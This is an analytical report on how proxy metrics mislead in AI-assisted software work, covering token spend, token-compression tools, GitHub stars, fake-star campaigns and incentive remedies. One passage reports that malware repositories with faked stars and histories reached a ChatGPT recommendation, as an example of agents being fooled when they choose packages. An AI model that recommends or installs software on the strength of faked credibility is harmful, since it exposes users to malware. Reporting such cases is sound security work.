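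From the first two rows, a manager might conclude that more than half of the tokens had been wasted. But the overall success rate stayed level only because gains on easy and medium tasks made up for a large loss on hard ones. Suppose an easy repair is worth $100, a medium one $200 and a hard one $1,000. For one task of each kind, the expected value falls from about $548 to $414, or by 24%. At $5 per million, the 11,700 tokens saved per task are worth about six cents. (The token counts leave out cached text, so they don't show how much the whole bill fell.)

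Two pairs of attempts to fix faults in xarray, a Python library, show that stopping early can either save tokens without harm or leave a fault in place. In one pair, the agent's first repair was correct. The economical employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the other kept asking for tests and documentation and used 33,602 tokens to reach a repair that was also correct. In the other pair, the first repair was wrong. The economical employee approved it after 4,456 tokens. The other asked whether existing code would still work, which led the agent to find and fix the fault, using 30,901 tokens in total. The economical employee would have had to know which repair was correct to stop at the right time in both cases.

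The evidence for the loss on hard tasks is weak because the experiment included only five of them. When Xu and colleagues compared matching attempts, the loss was 16.7 percentage points, with an interval from 24.5 points to zero. The loss also didn't appear on a set of school mathematics problems, where the economical employees used about half as many tokens and had more success on the hard problems as well.

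The simulation also can't show how real employees would respond to a savings target, because the researchers told the models how to behave, including when to stop. When they gave the models only the objective, success was the same in both groups and efficiency did not reliably differ. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of stopping early, but not about whether an incentive would make someone stop early.

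### Causal and extremal failures

Token counts and costs normally rise together because both depend on how many steps the agent takes. A tool that shortens command output reduces the token count without reducing the number of steps, and may add steps. This is causal Goodhart, because the company lowers the proxy, token count, in a way that hardly affects the bill, then expects the bill to fall as it would if the agent had done less work.

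A further problem is that a count of tokens saved measures the difference between the text a tool receives and the text it passes on. If an agent prints a log of 50,000 tokens and the tool cuts it to 5,000, the tool has saved 45,000 tokens. If the agent instead searches the log and reads only the 200 tokens it needs, the tool has saved nothing, although this method uses fewer tokens. The first method scores higher even if nobody games the count. If a company ranked engineers by tokens saved, they would also have a reason to choose the first method, which would add an adversarial failure.

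Extremal Goodhart appears when the cuts go too far. The first cuts often remove repetition, but further cuts remove text the agent needs. Weinberger and Hozez tested a rule for shortening the output of software tests. It removed 31.9% of the tokens but preserved only 56.1% of the important details, and it dropped lines that showed where an error occurred. A more cautious version removed 15.3% of the tokens and preserved 99.2% of the details. An engineer who chose between the two by tokens saved would pick the worse one.

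Compressed text can also break a process that expects the original. In an early test of RTK-ML, the agent sent search results directly to a command meant to count them. The tool had replaced the results with a summary, so the command counted the wrong things and gave no error message. Tool output fell by 40.3%, but the success rate was 93.3%, compared with 100% for the other versions. The researchers then changed the tool to leave such results uncompressed.

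The hard tasks in the simulation are another case where a rule that works under ordinary conditions stops working. Most of the checking that the economical employees skipped on easy tasks was redundant, but on hard tasks the first repair was more often wrong, so stopping early meant accepting more faults.

### When saving tokens lowers the bill

Ali and colleagues at the AI company Writer replaced the harness, the software that runs the agent, instead of compressing individual outputs. The harness decides what goes into the context at each step. They ran 22 business tasks on six models with Writer's old harness and then with its new one. Tokens per task fell by 38%. RTK-ML removed almost the same percentage, but the 38% here is of all the tokens the harness recorded. Estimated cost fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12 per task, and the median time fell by 44%. The average quality score was 0.81,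 compared with 0.78 before.

The old harness sent about 49 kilobytes of instructions at every step. The new one addresses the most expensive parts of the context by keeping unchanging text at the beginning, where the provider can cache it, putting changing text at the end, and summarising old history. In one check, 7,876 of 7,886 input tokens came from the cache.

Writer was testing its product against its own older software, and 22 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality. Quality fell in 7 of the 48 combinations of model and task type, all on the three smaller models. Still, the cost fell for every model, by 33% to 61%.

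Compressing tool output might also help more in everyday use than it did in Weinberger and Hozez's main experiment, where each run started from a single request. They examined 41 interactive sessions between developers and an agent, in which the text that a compression tool could shorten accounted for about 30% of the estimated cost, compared with 6% in the experiment. If a tool removed the same fraction of that text as in the experiment, the saving could reach about 9% of the bill. They present this as an upper limit because they did not measure how many extra steps the agents would take.

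## GitHub stars

A developer might take Caveman's 54,000 GitHub stars as a sign that it makes work faster or cheaper. That conclusion assumes both that a tool with many stars is good and that a good tool makes people more productive.

A GitHub star records only that a user clicked a button on a project's page. The click adds one to the project's star count and adds the project to the user's list of starred projects. The star stays until the user removes it, so the count can include people who stopped using the tool years ago.

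Even when stars show that people sincerely like a tool, they are doubtful evidence that it helps them. The developers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down, so they could have starred their tools in good faith. Most research on stars concerns whether they reflect sincere liking.

### Why people star projects

In March 2017, Borges and Valente emailed people who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects and asked them why (*What's in a GitHub Star?*, 2018). They received 791 answers, some with more than one reason.

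| Reason for the star | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| To show appreciation | 52.5% |
| To bookmark the project | 51.1% |
| Had used it or were using it | 36.7% |
| Someone recommended it | 4.6% |

Nearly two-thirds did not mention using the project, and one person had starred it to try it later.

In the same survey, 73% said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. The share among all developers may be lower, because everyone in the sample had recently starred something. *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (2026) cites this result as a reason why stars are a widely used proxy for adoption. The survey shows that developers look at stars, which gives project owners a reason to inflate them, but not that projects with more stars have more users.

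Borges and Valente also sorted projects by how quickly their stars had grown over a year, and asked their owners to explain the growth. In the fastest group, where the typical project's stars grew about fourteenfold, 16 of 22 owners credited posts on social media, mostly on the technology news site Hacker News. Only six mentioned the quality of the code or documentation. One project in this group was the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer, which gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. Most people probably starred it out of admiration, since few of them can have had a use for it.

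### Stars, downloads and installations

In *The Fault in Our Stars*, Koch, Klein and Johns (2024) compared stars with downloads for 925,978 projects in three programming languages. Using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships, they found a correlation of 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. More than a fifth of the PHP and Ruby projects had many downloads but few stars. Koch and colleagues think these are mostly small utilities that other software depends on. Developers whose programs install such a utility automatically may never learn its name, and so never star it.

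Stars were a better guide to installations. The researchers searched the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites for traces of 58 JavaScript libraries, and could load about 71% of the pages. The number of sites using a library correlated at 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads. All 58 libraries run in a browser and leave recognisable traces, so the result may not hold for other software.

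Even at 0.61, star counts can easily misjudge which of two projects is more widely used. React had 216,468 stars and the older library jQuery had 58,170, but jQuery was on 48,755 of the sites and React on 17,736. jQuery Migrate, which helps old jQuery code run on newer versions, was on 9,775 sites and had fewer than 2,000 stars.

### Detecting fake stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for stars that people had bought, exchanged or given for a reward. The data came from a public archive of GitHub activity and included 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. The team presented the work in April 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference.

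Sellers of GitHub stars can create new accounts for each order or reuse the same accounts to star many projects within the promised delivery times. Both methods leave a recognizable pattern, which the StarScout detector uses to identify purchased stars.

StarScout classes an account as low-activity if it has starred exactly one project and taken at most one other action, in the same project on the same day. It ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 suspected fake stars.

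In the **lockstep** signature, a group of at least 50 accounts has starred the same group of at least 10 projects, and each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Accounts that also write code or post comments can still match this signature.

The two signatures matched 6.0 million suspected fake stars. But a project with fake stars hasn't necessarily bought them, because sellers' accounts apparently also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects that, in at least one month, gained more than 50 suspected fake stars that made up more than half of that month's new stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of the project's stars overall. This left 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, which accounted for 3.81 million of the suspected fake stars.

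The researchers chose a threshold of 50 stars a month because sellers often set 50 as their minimum order. They acknowledge that the number is ad hoc, and it lets small purchases through. One seller on their list accepted orders of 20. A project that bought 40 stars a month for a year would gain 480 without reaching the threshold.

To validate the detector, He and colleagues tested it on a known malware network, where it found 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts. They then checked how many of the campaigns' repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub.

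| | In fake-star campaigns | Random comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories deleted | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts deleted | 57% | 4% |

The first test measures how many known fakes the detector catches, but not how many of the stars it flags are fake. The deletions are only indirect evidence of the latter, since GitHub also removes projects for spreading malware or infringing copyright.

Some of the suspected accounts and repositories are probably legitimate. The account of a newcomer who stars one project and never returns looks the same as a seller's throwaway account. He and colleagues calculate that even if 99% of the 18,617 repositories had bought stars, about 180 would not have. They therefore avoid naming any repository that isn't obviously malicious.

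### Who sells stars and who buys them

In July 2024, the researchers searched Google and found seven sellers who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 a star. Most promised delivery within hours or a week. At the lowest price, the 2,866 stars of the median project in Borges and Valente's top 5,000 would cost about $287. Other people exchange stars in messaging groups or on sites where users star one another's projects. Some projects offer gifts in return for stars. The makers of the database OceanBase did this, and their technology chief later apologised. GitHub's rules forbid all three practices.

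Most campaigns seem to have promoted malware. The deleted repositories often had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were disguised malware. About 84% of all campaign repositories were active for less than ten days. Such campaigns continued in 2026. Mascellino's *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (2026) reports that criminals used fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos to promote a program that steals cryptocurrency. On 30 November, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* described nine new accounts that had posted fake installers for AI tools, including FLUX and Qwen, within two hours. It warns that fakes like these use bought stars to reach GitHub's popular lists.

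Startups buy stars because some investors treat them as evidence that a product is viable, and job seekers buy them to improve their profiles. The evidence for these motives comes from earlier reports, since StarScout can't detect why anyone bought a star, but some of the projects it found are consistent with them. Among the surviving repositories that the researchers classified, AI projects were the second-largest category at 17%, after spam and phishing at 23%. Many of the AI projects were startup products or code for academic papers.

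Buying GitHub stars is an example of adversarial Goodhart, but buyers' motives have different origins. Malware distributors would want victims even if GitHub had no stars, so their exploitation of a number that developers already trust is adversarial misalignment. Investors who favour startups with many stars give founders a reason to buy stars, which is closer to a cobra effect. If investors stopped looking at stars, founders would have less reason to buy them, but malware distributors would still buy them.

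In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with such campaigns appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending lists, although the archive covered just five programming languages.

### What bought stars achieve

He and colleagues tested whether fake stars attract real ones by comparing each project's months with one another, much as the JetBrains study compared engineers' weeks. Their model is

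log(real stars this month) = 0.364 R₁ + 0.148 R₂ + 0.097 R + 0.074 F₁ + 0.029 F₂ − 0.045 F + p + t

R₁ and F₁ are the logarithms of the real and fake stars the project gained last month, and R₂ and F₂ are those for the month before. R and F are the logarithms of its total real and fake stars up to three months ago, p is the project's usual level, and t is the effect of the month.

A project that bought twice as many stars last month can expect about 5% more real stars this month (2^0.074 ≈ 1.05) and about 2% more next month. Twice as many real stars would have brought about 29% more. From the third month, the bought stars count only as old fake stars (F), and a project with twice as many of those gains about 3% fewer real stars each month. He and colleagues suggest that visitors who look past the count may find little else to recommend the project.

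These are correlations. The researchers note that a shortsighted maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that loses people's interest. The estimated short-term gain could also be too high, because a project might advertise honestly in the same month it buys stars, and the model counts any fake star the detector missed as real.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) avoided these problems by randomly choosing which projects got extra stars. They picked 100 of 622 new Python packages released in April 2023 and asked acquaintances to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each. The median package starred only by acquaintances soon had 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the median package with both kinds of stars had 69 more. Downloads did not clearly differ at any of five checks over the next five months, and the added stars did not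 seem to attract further stars.

The two results are compatible, since nobody could detect a 5% increase in the handful of stars a new package gets. But the experiment is harder to reconcile with three-quarters of developers saying they consider stars. Sixty-nine stars may be too few to impress anyone. One of Borges and Valente's respondents noticed only whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of stars. Shen and Sood also point out that developers have good reason to look beyond stars, because a bad package can break their software. For ethical reasons, Shen and Sood kept the number of stars they added small, so they can't rule out an effect from thousands of stars.

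AI agents that choose packages with little human oversight may be easier to fool. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) describes how the security firm Island investigated 88 malware repositories with faked stars, copies and histories. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best software of a certain kind, one of the 88 was among the top recommendations. Island could not tell whether the stars had influenced the recommendation.

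### Honest promotion

A project can also gain far more stars than its use would suggest without breaking any rule. In *Launch-Day Diffusion*, Kraishan (2025) followed 138 AI projects after they were posted on Hacker News. They gained an average of 121 stars in the first day and 289 in the first week, though most gained fewer than the average. Projects posted at the best time of day, between noon and 6 p.m. UTC, gained about 200 more stars than those posted at poor times. The posting time doesn't improve the software, though owners of better projects may also be better at choosing when to post.

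The most dramatic case is AutoGPT, an early AI agent that gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 after demonstrations of it spread on social media. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon et al., 2026) reports that AutoGPT tended to get stuck in loops that used up people's credit with AI providers. The paper also compares the stars of 15 agent frameworks with their numbers of code contributors. Five of the frameworks are shown below.

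| Framework | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 |
| LangChain | about 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| MetaGPT | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |
| Pydantic AI | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |

Zhang and colleagues used three signs to look for suspicious stars: an account no more than a week old, an empty profile, and a burst of at least 50 stars in an hour. Stars with at least two of these signs made up 27.7% of Langflow's total and 16.8% of AutoGPT's. The researchers don't claim that these stars are fake, since a wave of real enthusiasm can look the same. Even if all of them were fake, removing them would raise the last column only to 6.7 for Langflow and 11.3 for AutoGPT, still far below LangChain. Publicity probably explains much more of the gap than fraud does.

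Zhang and colleagues prefer contributors per 1,000 stars as a sign of adoption. This ratio has the advantage of falling when a project buys stars, but it also falls when honest publicity attracts them. AutoGPT has the second-most contributors of the 15 frameworks. If less publicity had left it with half as many stars, its ratio would be twice as high with the same contributors doing the same work. The ratio also leaves out everyone who uses a framework without contributing code to it.

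People can also inflate contributor counts. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) suspects that many people now try to impress employers by asking an AI model to find projects, find faults in them and propose fixes. They don't need to use the software to do this.

### If every star were sincere

Even if nobody bought or traded stars, a project's total would depend on how many people saw it as well as how much they liked it. A tool seen by 100,000 developers and starred by 2% of them gets 2,000 stars, while a tool seen by 5,000 and starred by 10% gets 500. The second tool has a quarter of the stars, even though developers who saw it were five times as likely to star it.

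This is regressional Goodhart, as we can see by taking logarithms:

log(stars) = log(share who star it) + log(people who see it)

The equation has the same form as M = G + noise, with appeal as the goal and exposure as the noise. Suppose the two are independent, their logarithms are normally distributed, and exposure has three times the variance of appeal on the logarithmic scale, as the noise did in the director's team. On that scale, the best estimate of a tool's appeal is then only a quarter as far from the median as its star count is. For a tool with 16 times the median number of stars, the estimate is twice the median appeal (16^¼ = 2), and the remaining factor of eight comes from exposure. The tool with the most stars is still the best first choice, as the highest count was in the director's team.

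A project's star count doesn't necessarily become a better measure of its appeal as it grows. The model by He and colleagues suggests that real stars attract more real stars, so a lucky launch can keep a project ahead for a long time. Even an accurate measure of appeal would be only a proxy for usefulness.

Stars are also distributed extremely unevenly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that only about 10 million of 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star, and that the highest totals roughly follow a power law. If exposure has a heavy tail and usefulness doesn't, the most-starred tools may be hardly better than average. But the number of dependents per project also has a heavy tail, which suggests that usefulness varies enormously too. Without knowing which tail is heavier, we can't say how far to trust the highest star counts as a sign of usefulness.

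### Downloads and dependents

Downloads are closer to use than stars are, because a computer has at least fetched the software. But *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that much of the download count can come from automatic copying between servers, testing systems that reinstall everything for each test, and other packages that pull in the software.

Downloads are also easier to fake than stars. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded each of 4,814 Python packages 100 times, and the official statistics counted these downloads. They did not need a seller or fake accounts. As with the stars, the higher counts did not lead to more downloads by other people.

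A project's dependents, the other projects that use it as a component, seem to be a more reliable measure than stars. Hao He and colleagues found 738 published packages linked to 229 of the repositories with fake-star campaigns. About 70% of these packages had no dependent packages. The security company Socket, which worked with the researchers, checked about two million lists of the components in its customers' software and found a package with a fake-star history in only 283.

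This shows that projects with bought stars rarely have real users, but it does not show that dependents are hard to fake. Investors look at stars, so founders may not have bothered to fake dependents. Anyone can publish an empty package that lists another as a dependency, and a script could publish hundreds. That takes more work than buying stars, and He and colleagues did not test whether people do it. Other signs of a healthy project are already being faked. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a catalogue of abuse on GitHub, includes false contributors and automatic updates that make a project look active.

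The number of dependents is a poor measure of usefulness for many AI developer tools. Developers run Caveman and RTK alongside their own code instead of building software on them, so either tool could be very useful and still have almost no dependents.

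## What the cases share and which remedies fit

Only two of the six cases include clear evidence of gaming. In one, engineers padded their token use, and in the other, sellers supplied fake GitHub stars. In the remaining four, the numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, even though nobody seems to have inflated them.

| Proxy | Goal | Who acts on the proxy | Does it mislead without a target? | Variants at work |
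|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token spend on leaderboards | Engineers who use AI well | Engineers who pad their usage, companies that set minimums | Yes | Adversarial, causal, extremal, regressional |
| Token spend at JetBrains | Useful output | Nobody, as far as the records show | Yes | Regressional |
| Number of people using a tool | Higher productivity | Companies that require its use | Yes | Causal |
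| Merged pull requests | Software that reaches users | A company that set a target, engineers with agents | Partly, since AI raises them faster than releases | Partly causal, possibly extremal |
| Tokens saved | A lower bill for the same work | Developers of token-saving tools and their users | Yes | Causal, extremal |
| GitHub stars | A useful tool | Sellers, founders, malware distributors | Yes, because publicity raises them | Regressional, adversarial |

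Every proxy in the table is at least partly misleading even without a target, so removing the target would stop the gaming but not necessarily make the metric useful. If everyone at Meta had stopped padding their token use, the company would probably have had something like the JetBrains data, in which token use was only a weak guide to commits. Without fake stars, GitHub star counts would still depend heavily on publicity.

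A manager who misreads a token count may promote the wrong person, even if nobody has inflated the count. If the manager rewards high counts, employees may also game the metric by using tokens they don't need, which the company then pays for.

Preventing gaming is therefore worth the effort only if the metric would be useful when everyone is honest. Token spend fails this test as a measure of output, but it is a good way to watch for runaway agents. The tokens-saved metric also fails, because the company can read its bill and check whether the work got done, so it doesn't need a proxy.

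### Noise and extreme scores

The usual remedy for regressional Goodhart is a second proxy whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the hypothetical director also asks colleagues to rate each engineer's work, and the ratings are as noisy as the pull request counts but have independent errors. Averaging the two scores halves the variance of the noise, from 3 to 1.5, and raises the correlation with the goal from 0.5 to 1/√2.5, or 0.63. The top-scoring engineer of the ten is then on average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, up from 0.77.

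Adding a count of commits would help much less, because an engineer whose tasks come in small pieces has many commits as well as many pull requests. If the errors in the two counts had a correlation of 0.8, the top engineer would be only 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Ratings are more informative but take colleagues' time, and friends may rate each other generously.

The director can also shrink scores towards the average, as in the estimate M/4. An engineer who merged 40 pull requests would then get a bonus for four extra ones instead of sixteen. Working out how much of the variation is noise requires several quarters of data or a second measure. Shrinking is also unfair to any engineer who really did deliver sixteen pull requests' worth of extra work, who would get credit for only four.

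A company can counter extremal Goodhart by limiting how much anyone gains from raising the metric. In the example where n pull requests are worth n − n²/200 points, the director could give no credit beyond 40 pull requests, the top of the range in which a straight line fitted well. Nobody would then have a reason to merge 200, which would be worth nothing. But an engineer who could have merged 100, worth 50 points, might stop at 40, worth 32.

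The director could also stop always choosing the top scorer. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) mentions a proposal for AI systems to choose randomly among alternatives, favouring better ones. This lowers the expected result. If the director drew at random from the top three engineers, the average choice would be 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on the goal instead of 0.77. Random choice is worthwhile only if the director suspects that the very highest counts come from something other than good work.

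Limits and targets also affect how people behave near them. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a saying from Soviet industry: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". Managers who greatly exceeded the plan could expect a harder one next time.

### Introducing a target in random order

A company can test whether a target causes the intended improvement by introducing it to teams at different times, in random order. Suppose four of twelve teams get a pull request target in January, four in April and four in July. If the January teams merge 25% more pull requests by the end of March but release no more than the other eight, the target has raised the proxy without raising output.

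He and colleagues could not make this comparison, because the company they studied announced its mandate to everyone at once.

*Incentive Redesign and Collaboration in Organizations* (2017) shows that a staggered change is practical. It studied a company that happened to change its incentive system in a random order, and found that incentives have social effects as well as individual ones. A staggered trial therefore carries the risk that engineers who don't yet have a target may react to colleagues who do.

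If the policy turns out to be good, the trial will have delayed its benefits. With only twelve teams, the company could also easily miss a modest effect. People may need more than three months to discover how to game a target, in which case the trial would make the target look safer than it is.

### Stakes, audits and secrecy

Removing the reward or penalty is the most direct remedy for a cobra effect, because it takes away the motive. But the company also loses any useful effect of the reward, such as getting a sceptical engineer to try an agent for the first time. The remedy also works only if employees believe the stakes are gone, and Amazon's employees did not believe it.

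Audits keep the reward but check how people earned it. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals that had a target for emergency waiting times. Some cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, or kept patients waiting in ambulances. According to the official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey was useful because the hospitals did not produce its numbers.

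A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cases that audits miss. If splitting a pull request earns an engineer an extra $50 and an audit catches one split in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 to make splitting unprofitable. Audits also require someone to read the work, and reviewers at the company with the mandate were already short of time.

A company can instead hide the metric. Manheim lists secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the metric after the fact as strategies for preventing gaming, each with trade-offs. For example, if the director draws lots at the end of the quarter to decide whether pull requests, colleagues' ratings or the number of customer complaints will determine the bonus, an engineer who has only padded the pull request count has a one in three chance of benefiting.

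Secrecy can make fear worse. An engineer who doesn't know which numbers count has a reason to look good on all of them, and cannot challenge an evaluation that rests on a faulty one. A secret metric would also stop working as soon as someone leaked it.

Keeping individual figures from managers is a better kind of secrecy, because it removes the threat without hiding the rules. Jenna Butler, who co-wrote the SPACE framework for measuring developer productivity, describes this practice in DX's *Five years later*. Her group reports broad trends to leaders but doesn't let individual managers or directors look at people's data, on the view that terrified workers are not productive. Managers therefore can't use the data to find an engineer who needs help. Amazon, by contrast, left individual token figures visible to managers.

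### Paying for the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an accurate measure of performance exists. The paper studies jobs with several tasks that compete for the same time and attention. For example, an owner who hires a builder to remodel a house can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder was attentive and gave good advice. A bonus for finishing on time would draw the builder's attention away from everything else.

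The same argument applies to an engineer who spends 40 hours a week writing code and reviewing colleagues' code. Suppose c hours of coding and r hours of review are worth 2√(c × r) points to the company. Twenty hours of each are worth 40 points, 30 hours of coding and 10 of review are worth about 35, and 40 hours of coding with no review are worth nothing. If the company pays only for merged pull requests, and the engineer cares only about pay, the engineer codes for all 40 hours. If the company pays a fixed salary instead, the engineer has no reason to refuse when it asks for an even split.

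The conclusion depends on people doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will, because workers may enjoy working up to some limit. In a job where nobody would do anything without a bonus, a fixed wage would be a poor contract.

When the two tasks are imperfect substitutes for the worker and the measure has no error, their formula for the best bonus per hour of the measured task becomes

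bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is what an extra hour of the measured task is worth to the company, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and s is how much of the unmeasured task each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of coding is worth $100, an hour of review is worth $150, and each extra hour of coding displaces half an hour of review, the best bonus is $25. If it displaces 40 minutes of review, the best bonus is zero. Beyond that the bonus should be negative, even though the company can measure coding perfectly. On the other hand, if coding makes an engineer readier to review, s is negative and the bonus should exceed $100.

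In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) similarly concludes that contracts rewarding a measure that differs from the employer's objective generally fail to produce the best possible incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In Baker's model, the worker knows more than the employer about the circumstances of each action. An engineer often knows whether an agent will help with a particular task, but a bonus for token use pays the same either way.

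Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence from fast food. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The theory attributes this difference to ownership, since franchisees lose money if they neglect the restaurant, while employed managers with a sales bonus could neglect it without losing any themselves. The evidence shows that companies often behave as the theory recommends, but not that they would do worse otherwise.

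The theory also suggests dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A company could then pay the first person by results and the second a fixed wage. This would be awkward for software teams, where the people who write code are usually the best qualified to review it.

### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

The remedies so far mostly assume that the manager knows the metric is only a proxy. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied what they call surrogation, in which managers forget this and treat a measure as the thing it represents. In two experiments, surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when it depended on several.

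Thomas and Uminsky recount that the bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with customers and measured them by cross-selling, or selling customers additional products. Intense pressure to cross-sell led employees to open 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The employees gamed the metric, but their managers had also let it replace the strategy of building long-term relationships.

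Surrogation can do harm even if no employee games anything. A director who has come to think of pull requests as productivity would think the invented engineer wasted an afternoon by talking a colleague out of an unnecessary component. The director would also see no need for an audit or a second proxy, since the count would seem to be the goal. Managers can surrogate even on a measure that doesn't affect pay, so removing the stakes doesn't fully prevent it.

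### SPACE and DORA's delivery measures

SPACE stands for satisfaction and wellbeing, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. "The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends choosing measures from at least three of these dimensions, with at least one measure that asks people about their experience. A team might combine merged pull requests, the time changes wait for review, and a survey question about interruptions.

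"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends using measures that are in tension with each other. In a 2021 interview with InfoQ, Nicole Forsgren, who started the project, gives an example of a single metric that led managers to turn on alerts for everyone on a team, which interrupted people's coding. A team that also tracked uninterrupted time would have been more likely to notice the problem.

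SPACE is a good remedy for regressional Goodhart if the chosen measures have different errors, and Choi and colleagues give some reason to expect it to reduce surrogation. But SPACE doesn't specify how much a fall in satisfaction should count against a rise in output, so the company has to make that hard decision. If the company combines everything into one score, engineers can raise whichever measure is easiest to raise and ignore the rest.

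An article in DX's newsletter by one of the framework's authors suggests choosing metrics that do some good even when people game them. Its example is the time a new employee takes to merge a first pull request. A manager can easily shorten it by assigning a trivial change, but the newcomer still has to set up their computer and learn how the team works. The article reports that even trivial first changes lead to better long-term results, but gives no figures. Token spend is a bad metric by this standard, since the easiest way to raise it is to leave an agent running.

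The research programme DORA offers five more specific measures, which Harvey divides into two groups in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Throughput covers the time from commit to deployment, how often a team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. Instability covers the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents. Deployments are closer to users than commits are, so these measures describe output better than any count of tokens or code.

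The two groups of metrics are supposed to balance each other, but a team can improve both by splitting its work into smaller deployments. Suppose a team deploys 20 times a month and four deployments fail, a failure rate of 20%. If it splits its harmless changes so that it deploys 60 times and four still fail, its deployment frequency triples and its failure rate drops to under 7%, but customers get the same software and the same four failures. The split might still be an improvement, since Harvey recommends small changes as easier to understand and repair.

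Harvey warns against turning the measures into goals, relying on just one, or comparing very different applications. The measures suit a team that wants to know where its own process is slow, but they can't show whether anyone needed the software.

### Team totals, session records and Agentic Work Units

Conaway argues that individual scores are harmful and company-wide totals meaningless, and suggests measuring tokens by team, application or use case. Reporting by team protects individuals and makes it easier to see changes that affect everyone. Suppose a new tool raises every engineer's output by four pull requests a quarter. If the noise in the director's model is independent from quarter to quarter, the change in one engineer's count varies by about ten pull requests from noise alone, which would hide the effect. The change in the average of ten engineers varies by only about three.

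Team averages are no better for ranking, though. If the company assigned engineers to teams at random, averaging would reduce the real differences between teams as much as the noise, and the correlation with the goal would still be 0.5.

Team bonuses also weaken each person's incentive. In a team of ten that shares a bonus equally, an engineer receives a tenth of what their extra effort earns, and in a team of a hundred only a hundredth. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the team's joint output. The weaker incentive helps if the metric is bad, because an engineer in the team of ten also gets only a tenth of the benefit of padding it.

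Records that link agent sessions to tasks, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended, would address a different problem by showing what the tokens were used for. An engineer might enter a ticket number at the start of each session, so that the company could compare the tokens spent on similar faults. The invented engineer's 80 million tokens would then be recorded under the payment fault instead of looking like two unproductive days. But even similar faults differ, and engineers under pressure could assign wasteful sessions to whichever ticket seemed most likely to excuse them. The records are more useful for investigating why a kind of task uses so many tokens than for ranking the people who do it.

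Salesforce calls token consumption a vanity metric and wants to count a new unit, the Agentic Work Unit (AWU), instead, according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026). Conaway presents AWUs as a way of looking at actual impact. Salesforce's *The Agentic Work Unit* defines an AWU as "one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent", but its examples are a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked.

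By that definition, AWUs measure activity. An agent that searches the same files twice invokes a tool twice. The agents that used the compression tool RTK-ML took more steps than ordinary agents without clearly succeeding more often, so they would probably have scored more AWUs while costing more. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, notes that the unit measures completed tasks, not business outcomes. Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* reports 1.6 billion AWUs in one quarter, up 111% from the quarter before. The increase shows that use of Salesforce's products is growing rapidly, but not that customers got twice as much from them.

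### Paying for verified work

OutcomeShare, a scheme proposed by Xu and colleagues, pays employees a share of the value of work that passes an independent check, and fines them for approving defective work. The size of the fine follows from

p × F = damage per defect

where p is the chance that an audit catches a defect and F is the fine. If a defect does $2,000 of damage and audits catch one in four, the fine is $8,000. An employee who neglects to check the work then expects to lose as much as the company does, and so has the right incentive to check it. The proof assumes that the employee doesn't mind risk and can actually pay the fine.

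The researchers estimated the results by applying payment rules to work that their simulated employees and agents had already produced.

| Employees told to | Payment | Correct deliveries per week | Defective deliveries per week | Company's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use more tokens | By token | 9.8 | 15.6 | −$5,429 |
| Economise | By token | 38.3 | 61.3 | −$14,746 |
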